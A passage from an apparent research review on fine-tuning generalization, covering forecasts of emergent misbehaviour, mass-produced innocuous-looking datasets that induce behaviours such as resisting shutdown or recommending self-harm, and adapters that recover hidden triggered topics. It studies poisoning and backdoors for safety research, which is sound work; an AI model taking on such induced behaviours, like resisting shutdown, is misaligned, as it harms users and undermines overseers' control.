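Frontier models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast. The best scored an AUROC of 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the misbehaviour increased than to a random case where it didn't. Models that forecast their own behaviour did worse than guessing.

A forecaster with separate steps reached 0.80 on models and datasets it hadn't been fitted to. One language model identifies any corrupting patterns in the dataset, and another scores how coherently the data pushes toward each kind of misbehaviour. A simple regression then combines these scores with how often each kind usually emerges and how often the model shows it before fine-tuning. The regression relied almost entirely on the dataset's strongest push toward any kind of misbehaviour, even when it was predicting a different kind.

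We would expect that result if bad data selects a generally bad character, but also if many kinds of misbehaviour share a direction or overlapping gradients, so the forecaster's success doesn't show which account is right. An account that claims to explain generalization should still forecast at least as well as this forecaster, using its own central quantity, whether that is evidence about the speaker or gradient similarity. Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, so a good forecast might not carry over to open conversation.

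Some of the best quantitative results discussed earlier are not forecasts in this sense. Mukherjee and colleagues predicted behaviour in a model they had left out of the fit, but they first had to measure how that model behaved on the training subject after fine-tuning. Computing excess description length also requires training the model first.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used automated search to produce 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary post-training data but cause one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. Earlier work had produced only dozens of them. The search tested candidates by fine-tuning a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and many of the datasets also caused these behaviours in larger models and other model families.

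Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to predict the behaviour that training on a dataset would cause, using 64 datasets whose effects ranged from obvious to surprising. The researchers were right in 63% of trials (guessing would give 50%), while a frontier language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets. Experts' intuitions about which traits go together are therefore a poor guide to what training will do, which is a problem for explanations that rely on those intuitions.

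The collection is a hard test for the persona account, because the search favoured datasets whose effects language models couldn't predict from reading them. A model's associations might differ from a reader's, so the fair test is to measure evidence in the model itself, as in the bird-name example, and compare it with gradient similarity. The test also needs datasets without side effects, because every dataset in the collection passed a filter for causing its target behaviour, and a theory that always predicted an effect would get a perfect score.

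### Models that describe their own weight changes

A blind test can also run in the opposite direction, from the weights back to the training. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe how fine-tuning had changed them. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, begins with thousands of copies of one model, each fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity. The researchers then train a single low-rank update, the adapter, that works on top of any of these copies. With $M_i$ as a tuned copy, $q_i$ as a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" and $y_i$ as the true answer, the adapter $A$ minimizes

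$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log p_{M_i\oplus A}(y_i\mid q_i),$$

where $M_i\oplus A$ is the copy with the adapter added. After training, the researchers add the adapter to copies it has never been trained with and ask the same question.

In the main experiment, each of 4,760 copies had a hidden favourite topic that it mentioned only when the prompt began with a secret code. The adapter trained on 4,660 of them and was tested on the other 100. It never received the code. A judge scored the adapter's answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. For Qwen3-4B, the adapter averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the copies directly and 1.38 for guessing the topic from their answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code.

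Nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary tuned model, which is a problem throughout this subject. Goel and colleagues solve it by choosing the answer first and building the model to fit it. But the adapter's success doesn't show how it works. It might read the weight change, or it might just trigger a weak form of the hidden behaviour and report that.

The failures suggest that the skill is narrow. An adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 at summarizing news stories that other copies had learned, and an adapter trained on the news stories scored 1.22 on hidden topics. Adapters that Goel and colleagues trained to report the secret code instead of the topic got none of the 100 test cases right in any of five models. The researchers suggest that finding the input that triggers a behaviour may be harder than finding the behaviour.

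With better transfer, the method could test the persona account directly. Researchers would train an adapter on copies of the model that had learned to play explicit characters from various periods, then add it to a copy trained only on archaic bird names. If training on the names selects a nineteenth-century speaker, the adapter's output should describe one. Researchers would also need to test a copy trained on current bird names, because the adapter might have learned only to output a period, whatever model it is added to.

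### Results that would refute each account

Each account of fine-tuning is testable in its strongest form, which rules out some result that is consistent with at least one other account. Researchers have not yet run most of the decisive tests.

| Account | Boldest prediction | Result that would refute it | Has anyone run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | The same fine-tuning data has opposite effects on two base models whose pretraining text gave that data opposite associations | Both models change in the same direction by about the same amount | No. Mukherjee and colleagues did find that the spread of unsafe advice depends on which layers are trained, which the strict version doesn't allow |
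| Reweighting | A tuned model can do only what the base model already did at a rate that training could have sampled | RL teaches a skill although the base model's success rate was far too low for any success to appear in the run | In part. ProRL solved tasks on which its starting model always failed, but that model had already learned from a stronger one, and a limited number of failures can't rule out rare successes |
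| Existing circuits | A new skill survives when researchers restore the base weights of the components that carry it | The skill disappears | Only for an old behaviour. Gupta and colleagues restored some weights in six heads, and cue-following barely changed |
| Directions | Restoring the base model's value along one direction, chosen in advance, removes the new behaviour on every kind of prompt | The behaviour persists, or training produces it another way when that direction is blocked | In part, with mixed results. Removing a direction cut misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5% in one model, but two penalties on persona features failed because misalignment emerged by another route |
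| New structure | The tuned model has features that the base model lacks in every context, and the new behaviour depends on them | The features turn up in the base model on other text, or a copy altered only by random noise seems to have just as many | No. The 134 chat-only features in Gemma 2 2B come from a comparison that can't exclude old features in new contexts |
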